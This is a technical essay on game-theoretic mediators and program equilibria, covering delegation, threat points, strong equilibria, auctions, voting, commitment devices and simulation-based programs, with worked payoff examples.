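The mediator announces a lottery $\psi_S \in \Delta(A_S)$ for every non-empty set $S$ of players, where $A_S$ is the set of joint actions open to the players in $S$. Each player then simultaneously picks an action or delegates to the mediator. If exactly the players in $S$ delegate, the mediator draws a joint action from $\psi_S$ and carries it out for them. The lottery depends on who has delegated, but not on the actions the other players pick.

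The mediator thus adds one strategy, "delegate", to each player's list. Everyone delegating is a mediated equilibrium if nobody gains by leaving alone. Writing $N$ for the set of all players, this means that for every player $i$ and every action $b_i$:

$$\sum_{a} \psi_N(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}} \psi_{N\setminus\{i\}}(a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i, a_{-i})$$

Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues use this definition in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. It covers what Monderer and Tennenholtz call minimal mediators, which learn only who has delegated. Other mediators may also take messages from the players.

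These inequalities are easier to satisfy than the obedience inequalities for recommendations. Players decide whether to delegate before they hear anything, so delegating has to be worthwhile only on average, not after each possible piece of advice. The mediator can also make staying out unattractive by choosing the lottery on the right-hand side, which applies only if player $i$ stays out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken

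In the data swap, the rule described earlier (cooperate for both if both delegate, defect for a lone delegator) enlarges the game to:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to delegate. Delegating does as well as defecting against a player who stays out, and better against one who delegates, so a player can safely delegate without being confident that the other will.

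In Chicken, let the mediator yield for both drivers if both delegate, and dare for a driver who delegates alone:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

A driver who leaves while the other delegates gets at most 2, so (6, 6) is now stable. Private advice could achieve at most 5.25 each. Delegation is also much more robust to mistakes about the payoffs, because a driver loses at least 4 by leaving, while a driver told to "yield" under the best private advice was indifferent about obeying.

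The threat in Chicken is harsher than it needs to be. If the mediator dares for a lone delegator with probability $p$, the driver outside gets $7 - 7p$ by daring and $6 - 4p$ by yielding. Neither exceeds 6 when $p$ is at least 1/7. With $p = 1/4$, the driver outside gets at most 5.25, and a lone delegator who meets a daring driver crashes only a quarter of the time.

### Every individually rational payoff

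The same method works in any finite game. A mediator can sustain exactly those joint lotteries that give every player at least their threat point.

To prove the first half, take a lottery $p$ over joint actions with expected payoffs $v_i \ge t_i$, where $t_i$ is player $i$'s threat point.

1. Let the mediator play $p$ if everyone delegates, so $\psi_N = p$.
2. For each player $i$, find a joint lottery over the other players' actions that holds $i$ down to $t_i$. One exists by the definition of the threat point.
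3. Let the mediator play this lottery if everyone except $i$ delegates.
4. Choose the lotteries for all other sets in any way.

A player who leaves alone then gets at most $t_i$, while staying gives $v_i$, so nobody gains by leaving. The second half holds because player $i$ can stay out and play a best reply to whatever lottery the mediator announces for the others. That gives $i$ at least $t_i$, so no mediated equilibrium can give $i$ less.

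The proof uses only the lotteries for the full set of players and for sets with one player missing, which with ten players is 11 of the 1,023 lotteries. The others matter when players leave in groups. With three or more players, step 2 may require the mediator to correlate the punishers' actions, which players cannot do by randomising separately.

The mediator does not always need to punish a player who leaves. As Davis and colleagues note, any correlated equilibrium is also a mediated equilibrium, because the mediator can keep playing the same lottery for the remaining players. This also works for every coarse correlated equilibrium, where players prefer the device to any fixed action chosen in advance. In the three-action game above, the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3, but the mediator can toss a coin between Centre with Middle, which pays 7 and 2, and Bottom with Right,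 which pays 2 and 7. Each player then expects 4.5, while a player who leaves can expect at most 3.5 if the mediator keeps tossing the coin for the other.

The mediator does need a threat to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If it kept cooperating for a lone delegator, the other player would choose not to delegate and would defect for a payoff of 3.

### Carrying out the punishment

The proof depends on commitment in step 3. Once a player has stayed out, those who delegated may be better off if the mediator drops the punishment. They can't cancel it, because they have handed over their actions and the mediator follows the rule it announced.

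This matters more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma the punishment is to defect, which a lone delegator would want to do anyway. In Chicken the punishment is to dare, which gives the delegator 7 if the other driver believes the threat and yields. If the other driver doesn't believe it and also dares, they crash, and the delegator gets 0 instead of the 2 from yielding.

The survey *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* describes a game in which punishing the other player always hurts the punisher. Player 1 can open with a safe move, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 8, or with a generous move. After the generous move, player 2 can be fair, which gives both 5, or greedy. If player 2 is greedy, player 1 can accept it, for payoffs of 2 and 10, or retaliate, for 1 and 0. A rational player 1 would accept, so player 2 would be greedy, and player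 1 therefore opens with the safe move. If player 1 can instead delegate the whole sequence to a mediator that makes the generous move and retaliates against greed, player 2 does best to be fair, and both get 5. Player 1 gains 2 and player 2 loses 3, so a credible threat can benefit one player at the other's expense.

### What delegation gains, and where it fails

Davis and colleagues measure the power of delegation in games where each player sends a job to a machine and wants it finished quickly. In one example, $n$ players choose between two machines. The left machine always takes slightly more than 1 unit of time, $1 + \varepsilon$. The right machine takes 1 unit if all $n$ jobs go there and no time otherwise. The right machine is always faster for a player, whatever the others do, so everyone chooses it even with advice, and the total delay is $n$.

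A mediator can instead pick one player at random for the left machine, which cuts the total delay to $1 + \varepsilon$ and each player's expected delay to $(1 + \varepsilon)/n$. If a player stays out, the mediator sends everyone else to the right machine, and the player outside waits at least 1 unit. Carrying out this threat makes all the delegating players wait too. The mediator would still deter players from staying out if it carried out the threat with a probability just above $(1+\varepsilon)/n$ and otherwise still sent one delegator to the left machine.

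When all jobs have the same size, a mediator can always achieve the lowest possible total delay by drawing lots to decide which jobs get the longer delays. This can fail when sizes differ. Suppose the jobs have sizes 1 and 2.41, and delay is 1 per unit of load on the fast machine and 3.83 per unit on the slow one. If each job's delay is weighted by its size, the best arrangement puts the small job alone on the slow machine, for a weighted total of 9.66. But the small job then waits 3.83, which is more than its threat point of 3.41, the longest delay the large job can impose on it if it chooses the fast machine. No mediator can do better than putting both jobs on the fast machine, which gives a weighted total of 11.66, about 21% above the optimum.

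Davis and colleagues prove that 21% is the worst case for two jobs when delays are proportional to load. For more jobs, they know only that the best mediated equilibrium is within a factor of about 2.6 of the optimum. If delays can be any increasing function of load, the best mediated equilibrium is no better than the best Nash equilibrium in some games with jobs of different sizes.

### When groups leave together

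Mediated equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, rules out only profitable deviations by a single player. Players who can talk to each other might deviate as a group. In a strong equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1959, no group can jointly change its actions so that all its members gain.

Strong equilibria rarely exist because they must meet two requirements that often conflict. The outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so that no single player gains by deviating, and no other outcome may be better for everyone, so that the group of all players can't gain either. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium because its only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, fails the second requirement. But an agreement to cooperate wouldn't hold, since each player would break it. A weaker concept, coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, therefore counts only deviations from which no smaller group of the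 deviators would deviate in turn. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, although both players still prefer mutual cooperation.

A mediator can remove the conflict. A *strong mediated equilibrium* is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator. In both tables above, everyone delegating is a strong mediated equilibrium. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, reports existence results for symmetric games, where all players have the same actions and the payoffs don't depend on the players' identities.

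The main result is that every *balanced* symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. To see what balance requires, let $w(s)$ be the largest total that a group of $s$ players can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and let $w(n)$ be the highest total in the payoff table. A symmetric game is balanced if no group can guarantee itself more per member than all players together can get per head:

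$$\frac{w(s)}{s} \le \frac{w(n)}{n} \quad \text{for every group size } s$$

If everyone delegates, the mediator picks a joint action with the highest total payoff and assigns the roles at random, so each player expects $w(n)/n$. If a group of $s$ players leaves, the mediator plays to minimize the group's total payoff, as in a zero-sum game, and holds it to at most $w(s)$. The players who left then average at most $w(s)/s$, so at least one of them doesn't gain. In Chicken, $w(1)/1 = 2$ and $w(2)/2 = 6$, so the condition holds.

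An equilibrium is $k$-strong if no group of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together. Even without balance, every symmetric game with $n$ players has a $k$-strong mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff if $k! = 1 \cdot 2 \cdots k$ divides $n$. The players can then split evenly into groups of any size $j$ up to $k$. Each group could guarantee itself $w(j)$, so the highest total is at least $(n/j)\,w(j)$, which is the inequality above for $s = j$. Tennenholtz adds that if $k!$ does not divide $n$, a $k$-strong mediated equilibrium may or may not exist. He illustrates the theorem with Israel's parliament, which has $120 = 5!$ members, so a mediator could protect it against groups of up to five in any game that treats its members alike.

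In some games, no mediator can keep every group of players from leaving. Suppose three players divide 300 coins by majority. Each names a division, and if two or more name the same one, it takes effect; otherwise nobody gets anything. Whatever the mediator plans, there are two players who together expect at most 200 coins. They can leave and both name a division that gives each of them more, and the mediator can't punish them because it has only the third player's vote.

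### Mediators that see the other players' actions

A minimal mediator knows which players haven't delegated but not what actions they chose. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study mediators with different amounts of information, including those that observe these actions. A network router is the natural example. If all the players' messages pass through it, it can read them before it acts for its clients, even if it can't change them.

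A mediator can punish a player who doesn't delegate more effectively if it sees that player's action. Suppose the mediator and the player each pick heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. If the mediator can't see the player's choice, it can toss a coin and hold the player to 0 on average. If it sees the choice, it can always pick the other side and hold the player to −1. But a player who could see the mediator's draw before choosing would always win 1, so a minimal mediator must keep its draw secret until everyone has moved.

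A fully informed mediator can establish strong equilibria in many games that are not symmetric. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call a game minimally fair if all players have the same actions and those who choose the same action get the same payoff. In any such game, a fully informed routing mediator can bring about the *max-min fair* outcome as a strong equilibrium. Roughly, this is the outcome that gives the worst-off player as much as possible.

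Their paper on group dominant strategies sets a much stronger requirement. Everyone delegating is an equilibrium in group dominant strategies if no group can find a joint action that makes all its members better off than delegating, whatever the players outside the group do. A player then needs no beliefs about the others. The prisoner's dilemma with the mediator above has this property, even though the mediator sees only who delegates. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that it is, in a sense, the only such example for a mediator that cannot see the actions of players who do not delegate.

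Full information lets a mediator establish an equilibrium in group dominant strategies in games with the following structure. Once the actions of any set of players are fixed, some group among the others can guarantee each of its members the highest payoff that member can get in the remaining game. The mediator settles the actions of that group, then repeats the step with the players still left. Some congestion games in which a facility becomes more valuable as more players use it have this structure. Zero-sum games and job scheduling in general do not allow such an equilibrium.

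Chicken shows why even a fully informed mediator often fails this test. If player 2 dares, delegating is a best reply for player 1 only if the mediator yields for player 1. But then player 2 gets 7 by daring and won't settle for 6. The mediator can't both do the best for its clients in every situation and threaten to punish players who don't delegate.

### Auctions

Bidders in an auction usually don't know what the item is worth to the others. A mediator can ask each bidder who delegates how much they value the item before it bids for them.

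For example, suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If both delegate and report their values, the mediator bids 6 for the first and 0 for the second, so the first wins and gains 4. If only one delegates, the mediator bids that bidder's full value. A bidder who doesn't delegate must then pay at least the other's value to win, which is also the price the mediator would have obtained for them. Lying to the mediator doesn't help either, since a winner's report doesn't affect the price they pay. The punishment again relies on commitment, because a lone delegator who wins pays their full value and gains nothing.

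Ashlagi and colleagues extend the theory of mediators to games with private information and apply it to position auctions, in which advertisers bid for ranked slots on a web page. They give conditions on the auction under which a mediator can bring about the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves outcome without changing the auction's rules. In this outcome, the advertisers who value clicks most get the best slots, and each pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

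### Voting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that if at least three candidates can win under a voting rule and no voter is a dictator, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia ask whether a mediator can make honesty stable by punishing voters who misreport.

In one of their examples, three voters rank five candidates under the Borda rule, which gives a voter's favourite 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0:

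| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 points** | a | b | d |
| **3 points** | b | a | c |
| **2 points** | c | c | b |
| **1 point** | d | d | a |
| **0 points** | e | e | e |

If all three voters are honest, b wins with 9 points. Voter 1 prefers a and can make it win, with 8 points, by swapping b and e on the ballot so that b comes last. A mediator holding the other two ballots could respond by ranking e first on both, so that e wins. All three voters like e least, so each is worse off than under honest voting. Because the punishment also hurts voters 2 and 3, they need a mediator to make the threat credible.

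Groups are again harder to deter than individuals. Suppose five voters each name one of four candidates. Two favour a, and the other three favour b, c and d respectively but all like a least. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes. The three can elect b by all naming it, and a mediator that holds the other two votes cannot prevent this. Peleg and Procaccia say that, to the best of their knowledge, all common voting rules have this weakness.

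Feasible elimination procedures are a natural family of rules under which honesty is stable against every group. Each candidate has a quota of voters needed to eliminate it, and the quotas sum to one more than the number of voters. A group that size can eliminate the candidate if all its members like it least among those remaining. Each voter takes part in only one elimination, and the last candidate left wins. With quotas of 2 for a and b and 1 for c and d, two of the three voters who dislike a would eliminate it immediately.

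Under these procedures the mediator needs to know only who has left. If it can also see how they vote, other rules work too, including one that can select any candidate that the voters do not unanimously rank below another.

These results require the mediator to know everyone's true preferences in advance, since it has to choose a punishment that the liars dislike. Peleg and Procaccia reply that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes the liar has the same knowledge, and that small committees often discuss their views before they vote. This is reasonable for a committee, but it doesn't show how the mediator could learn the preferences of voters who hide them. Honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. Their follow-up, *Implementation by mediated equilibrium* (2007), instead studies which voting goals a mediator can achieve in every equilibrium, and finds that these include prominent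 ones that can't be achieved with strong equilibrium alone.

### Payments and one-sided commitments

A party that promises payments lets players choose their own actions but changes what they earn. It can bring about any Nash equilibrium at no cost. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz extend this result to groups, showing that promises alone can make an outcome group dominant at zero cost exactly when it is a strong equilibrium.

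A mediator can achieve more with payments and delegation together than with delegation alone. In Chicken, a mediator without payments cannot make delegating the best choice whatever the other driver does, because it can punish a daring driver only by causing a crash. Suppose the mediator also promises to pay 3 to a driver who delegates alone and ends up in a crash. Delegating against a daring driver then gives 3, compared with 2 from yielding. Delegating is now the best choice whatever the other driver does, and the mediator pays nothing if both delegate. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove more generally that a fully informed mediator with both powers can make the max-min fair outcome of any minimally fair game group dominant at zero cost.

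The players can also pay each other. In the data swap, they could sign a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. A lone cooperator would then get 2 and a lone defector 1, so cooperating would be dominant. Both players have to accept the contract, and somebody has to enforce the payment. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that unilateral promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

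Unconditional commitments to an action are weaker still. If one agent in the data swap binds itself to cooperate, the other takes the data and defects. In Chicken, a driver who can commit first will commit to daring and get 7, leaving the other with 2. Commitment supports mutual cooperation only if it depends on what the other player does, and the mediator's rule provides this condition for a player who delegates.

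### Refusing to delegate, and choosing the rule

No mediator can make delegation the only equilibrium if the original game has a Nash equilibrium, as every finite game does. Suppose everyone stays out and plays that equilibrium. If one player delegates alone, the mediator plays some lottery over that player's actions. The player could have played the same lottery without the mediator, so delegating can't improve on a best reply, and nobody gains by being the first to delegate. In the data swap, universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium.

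How likely this is depends on the mediator's rule. Players in the data swap who refuse to delegate are using a weakly dominated strategy, since delegating is never worse than defecting. In Chicken with the harsh rule, delegating is never worse than daring, and once both drivers rule out daring, delegating is better than yielding whatever the other does. Under the milder rule with $p = 1/4$, delegating can be worse than daring, since against a driver who yields, daring gives 7 and delegating gives only 6.25. Milder punishment reduces the damage when a player fails to delegate by mistake, but it gives players less reason to delegate.

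Someone also has to choose the mediator's rule, and Tewolde and colleagues let the players do so. Each player proposes a mediator, then votes by approving as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random, and the players then decide whether to delegate to it. Using all the proposed mediators at once would create a new problem, because players might delegate to different ones.

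Their Theorem 1 covers this whole process. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of the original game and $a$ a joint action that gives every player more than $s^*$ does. Then there is a subgame perfect equilibrium with payoffs $u(a)$, meaning that the players' strategies are best replies to each other from every stage onwards. The proof uses a mediator $\mu$ that plays $a$ if everyone delegates and otherwise plays $s^*_i$ for each player $i$ who does. Every player proposes $\mu$, approves only $\mu$, delegates if $\mu$ wins, and plays $s^*_i$ if anything else wins. One can check this from the last stage backwards:

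- If another mediator wins, the others play $s^*$, so each player does best to play their part of it.
- If $\mu$ wins, a player who stays out faces $s^*$ and gets at most $u_i(s^*)$, while delegating gives $u_i(a)$.
- Everyone therefore wants $\mu$ to win, and has no reason to propose or approve anything else.

The theorem covers fewer outcomes than the general result on threat points, because $a$ must be better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium. But the punishment no longer hurts anyone who carries it out, since $s^*$ consists of best replies. The theorem applies to mutual yielding in Chicken, with the mixed equilibrium as $s^*$. If only one driver delegates, the mediator dares for that driver with probability 1/3, and the other driver gets 14/3 instead of 6.

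The voting stage doesn't remove conflicts over how to divide the gains. The proof also works if $a$ is a lottery. In the data swap, player 1 could propose a mediator that cooperates for both players with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects for player 1 and cooperates for player 2. Player 1 would expect 2.4 and player 2 would expect 1.2, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. In one equilibrium, both players propose and approve this mediator. In another, they choose the same mediator with the roles reversed.

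## Theorems comparing a mediator with programs that read each other

A mediator that plays for those who delegate can sustain any joint lottery that gives every player at least their threat point. Players can achieve much of this without a mediator if their programs can read each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Every program receives the text of the others and outputs a mixed strategy for its own player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

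In the data swap, both companies could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, so each company gets 2. If one company submits any other program, the other company's program defects, and the company that deviated gets at most 1. Because the program only compares the two texts and doesn't have to predict what the other program will do, the two programs can't get stuck waiting for each other's decisions.

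Suppose each company chooses among this matching program, a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier table for the data swap with a mediator, with "submit the matching program" in place of "delegate". Submitting a program that ignores its input corresponds to staying out. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are best replies to each other.

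### What comparing code can achieve

Tennenholtz's main result is a folk theorem, the usual name for a proof that equilibria can produce every feasible and individually rational payoff. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where players support such payoffs by threatening to punish deviations in later rounds. Here the threat is in the code. The program lists a target strategy for each player and, for each player $i$, the strategies with which the others punish $i$. When it runs, it does the following:

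1. It compares its own text with player 1's program. If they differ, it plays its part in punishing player 1 and stops.
2. It repeats this for every other player in turn.
3. If all the texts match, it plays its own player's part of the target.

All players submit the same text, and each copy looks up which player it is acting for. The programming language has no loops, so every program stops.

The programs randomise independently of each other, which limits the theorem in two ways. The target must be a payoff that the players can produce by independent randomisation. The punishers must also act independently, so the threat point becomes

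$$\hat t_i = \min_{s_{-i} \in \prod_{j \ne i} \Delta(A_j)} \; \max_{s_i} \; u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

With two players, $\hat t_i$ equals the threat point $t_i$ that a mediator can enforce, because there is only one punisher. With three or more players, $\hat t_i$ can be higher than $t_i$. Neither limit applies to a mediator, because it can draw joint actions.

Tennenholtz remarks that one may view the computer that runs the programs as a mediator. The comparison is imperfect, because the computer has no rule of its own (the promises and threats are all in the players' programs) and need not have the authority to carry out the actions those programs select. The players must still trust it, or something else, to guarantee that the code they read is the code that runs.

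### Commitment devices

Programs are one kind of *commitment device*. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) use this term in *A commitment folk theorem* for anything that selects a player's action based on the device the other player has chosen. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma through lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, they cooperate.

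A commitment device has to respond to the other player's device rather than to their action, because two commitments that respond to actions can be impossible to satisfy together. If two shops each advertise that they will sell for $50 less than any competitor, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Similarly, if one player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each device to specify an action for every device it might meet. In their model, a player can also decline to commit, and the other player's device then cannot react to the action that player chooses. A minimal mediator likewise cannot react to the actions of players who stay out.

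### Shared chance

Kalai and colleagues use the following game to show why independent randomisation isn't enough:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is dominant, so a mediator that only recommends cannot improve on a payoff of 2 each. The players would do much better by tossing a coin for who gets the 10, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. The player who loses the toss would still want to fight, so the players also need a way to commit.

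Programs that compare code provide the commitment but not the coin. If both players fight with probability $f$, each expects

$$2f^2 + 10f(1-f) = 10f - 8f^2$$

which is highest at $f = 5/8$, where it equals 3.125. This is the best symmetric payoff in Tennenholtz's model. A mediator can toss the coin for two delegating players and fight for a player who delegates alone, so it achieves 5.

The players can also produce the coin toss themselves, with a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player writes a 0 or a 1 into their program. If the two programs are otherwise identical, player 1 gets the 10 when the digits match and player 2 gets it when they differ. If the programs differ in any other way, both fight. If one player picks their digit by a fair coin toss, the digits match with probability 1/2 whatever the other player writes, so if both players do this, neither can gain by choosing a digit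 deliberately. A player who submits a different kind of program gets at most 2.

The general construction works for any finite two-player game. Each player submits a proposed joint lottery, a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals match, the fractional part of $r_1 + r_2$ determines which joint action the lottery selects. Otherwise both players use their fallback actions. In equilibrium they propose the same lottery, draw their numbers uniformly, and draw their fallback actions from the strategy that holds the other player to the threat point. The fractional part of $r_1 + r_2$ is uniform if either number is, so neither player can influence the lottery alone.

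This gives exactly the individually rational payoffs that a mediator can sustain. With two players and no private information, a mediator therefore adds nothing to what commitment devices can achieve. Tennenholtz's set of payoffs is smaller because he considers only equilibria in which each player submits one program for certain, whereas the players in Kalai and colleagues' construction choose their devices at random.

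But a player who chooses at random beforehand has to keep the choice secret. In a variant of the game above, a player can fight in either of two styles. Player 1 does better if the styles differ, and player 2 does better if they match, so a player who punishes the other has to choose a style unpredictably. If the punisher's device already contains the result of the draw, the opponent's device might read it and respond. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by excluding devices that react to the other player's fallback action. Tennenholtz's programs avoid the problem by outputting a mixed strategy, so the draw happens only after the programs have read each other.

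*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) drops the restriction to programs without loops and instead reduces players' payoffs as their programs take longer to run. The resulting equilibria also include correlated play, but only for payoffs down to the *pure* minimax, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to with fixed actions.

### Hidden joint punishment

With three players, a mediator can add something even when the target needs no shared chance. Suppose players 1 and 2 each pick 0 or 1, and player 3 picks L or R. Player 3's payoffs are:

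| | Players 1 and 2 pick 0, 0 | They pick different numbers | They pick 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 3 picks L** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 3 picks R** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Players 1 and 2 each get 1 minus player 3's payoff. To punish player 3, they need to pick the same number without player 3 knowing which.

If they randomise independently, picking 1 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, player 3 gets $1 - xy$ from L and $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$ from R. For both to be below 3/4, $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$ would each have to exceed 1/4, so their product would have to exceed 1/16. But the product equals $x(1-x) \cdot y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/16 because $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$ are each at most 1/4. The best independent punishment is therefore for each to toss a fair coin, which leaves player 3 with 3/4.

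A mediator can toss a single coin and play either 0, 0 or 1, 1 for them. Player 3 then gets 1/2 on average from either action. No punishment can push that average lower, because player 3 can always secure 1/2 by picking L or R at random.

The players can produce the payoffs (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) without correlation if player 3 picks L and players 1 and 2 each pick 1 with probability $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. A mediator can make this stable. If player 3 stays out, the mediator uses the joint coin toss, so player 3 gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. If player 1 or player 2 stays out, the mediator picks 0 for the other and L for player 3, so the player who stayed out gets 0. In Tennenholtz's model these payoffs are not a program equilibrium, because player 3 can submit a different program and get at least 0.75.

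A shared source of random numbers doesn't solve the problem if player 3's program can read it too. Suppose all three programs see the same coin toss, and players 1 and 2 pick 0, 0 on heads and 1, 1 on tails. Player 3's program can then pick L on heads and R on tails and always get 1, which is more than it gets against independent punishment. Whatever numbers the programs share, once player 3's program has read them, any randomness left in the choices of players 1 and 2 is independent, so player 3 can still get at least 3/4. A shared seed can still help players coordinate on a target, because that doesn't require hiding anything from player 3.

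If the other two players' programs could work out player 3's strategy before acting, they could hold player 3 to at most 1/2 even without a joint coin toss. They would both pick 1 if player 3 picked L with probability 1/2 or more, and both pick 0 otherwise. But player 3's program might try to predict theirs in the same way, and then the programs might all run forever. Tennenholtz's programs only compare texts, so they can't make such predictions.

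The punished player must not see the draw, and a mediator is only one way to ensure this. Kalai and colleagues note that their devices extend to any number of players, with the punishers jointly controlling the lottery that selects the punishment. This works as long as the punished player's device cannot react to the punishers' numbers.

Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, replace this restriction with encryption. Each player commits to a plan that depends on what the others recommend, an idea from earlier work by Takuro Yamashita, and not directly on the others' commitments. At the start, every player publishes an encrypted message containing their private information and a random number. Each player then splits the key into two parts and sends each part privately to a different group of three players. Only after this do the players learn whether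 anyone has deviated, when it is too late to change the messages. They then report the key parts they hold. Three players hold each part, so if one lies, the other two outvote them. The theorem therefore needs at least seven players, a sender and six recipients. With at least seven players and no private information, the players can sustain every joint lottery that gives each of them at least the threat point $t_i$, including those that need correlated punishment.

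*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) uses a related idea for repeated games. The punishers draw their joint actions from a source of randomness that the punished player cannot predict, so that player can expect only a negligible gain.

### Programs that simulate each other

Comparing code is a brittle way to cooperate. If two programmers write the same rule with different variable names, their programs will defect on each other. Even if everyone wants to cooperate, they must first agree on the exact text. A mediator avoids this problem by publishing one rule, so the players only have to decide whether to delegate.

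A program that responds to the other program's behaviour would be more robust. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes one that cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each step ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$ by cooperating unconditionally, so the chain eventually stops and every earlier step copies the cooperation. The expected number of simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or 99 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

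In the data swap, suppose a company submits a program that defects with probability $q$ against Oesterheld's program. The company gains $q$ by keeping its own data, but Oesterheld's program then defects with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q$, which lowers the company's payoff by $2(1-\varepsilon)q$. The deviation therefore doesn't raise the company's payoff if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2. This result doesn't depend on how the company's program is written or how it reaches its decision.

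With three players, the obvious extension often runs forever. If each program simulates both of the others with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the number of simulations tends to grow at each level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, calculate that the process stops with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this bound is about 1%.

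A program that simulates just one of the other players' programs, chosen at random, will halt, but the simulation may not reveal whom to punish. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish one of them by transferring some of that player's payoff to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2's and that program defects, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

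Cooper and colleagues therefore let each program first work out its place in an imagined repeated game. The program receives a random sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ of numbers between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the number of entries before the first one below $\varepsilon$. It then proceeds as follows:

1. If $T = 0$, the program acts at once, as in the first round of the repeated game.
2. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with one or more entries removed from the start of the sequence, which places them in earlier rounds.
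3. It treats the results as the history of play and responds as a player in the repeated game would, for example by punishing the first player who deviated.

A program cannot behave differently when it is simulated, because its input looks like any other random sequence. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so storing the results keeps the expected running time finite.

If all programs receive the same random sequence, this construction can sustain any correlated target that gives every player strictly more than $\hat t_i$. The threat points $\hat t_i$ are those for independent punishment because the punished player's program can also read the shared sequence.

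Without a shared sequence, the programs can achieve less. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

To punish a defector effectively, both of the others need to hire a lawyer at the same time. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and does so in such a way that its choice is the same in every round that another program simulates. Each of the other programs then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer with probability at most 9/16. If they do so, pirate 1 gets 9. If only one does or neither does, pirate 1 gets 14 from defecting or 10 from cooperating,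 which averages 13. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{9}{16} \cdot 9 + \tfrac{7}{16} \cdot 13 = 10.75$$

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond to a detected defection by defecting themselves, the punishment is slightly harsher, but pirate 1 still expects about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that rely on simulation alone can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, provided that they don't use the threat of running forever.

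Programs that compare code avoid this problem because both of the other programs detect a changed text with certainty. A mediator also avoids it, because it knows who has delegated and can hire lawyers for both remaining pirates whenever one stays out. Simulation is more robust than comparing code, but it gives up this common knowledge that someone has deviated.

The restriction matters less in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, as in the data swap. In these games, simulation can sustain every combination of payoffs that independent randomisation can produce and that gives each player $i$ more than $\hat t_i$. Whether the punishers' actions coincide doesn't matter, because each action affects the payoff separately.

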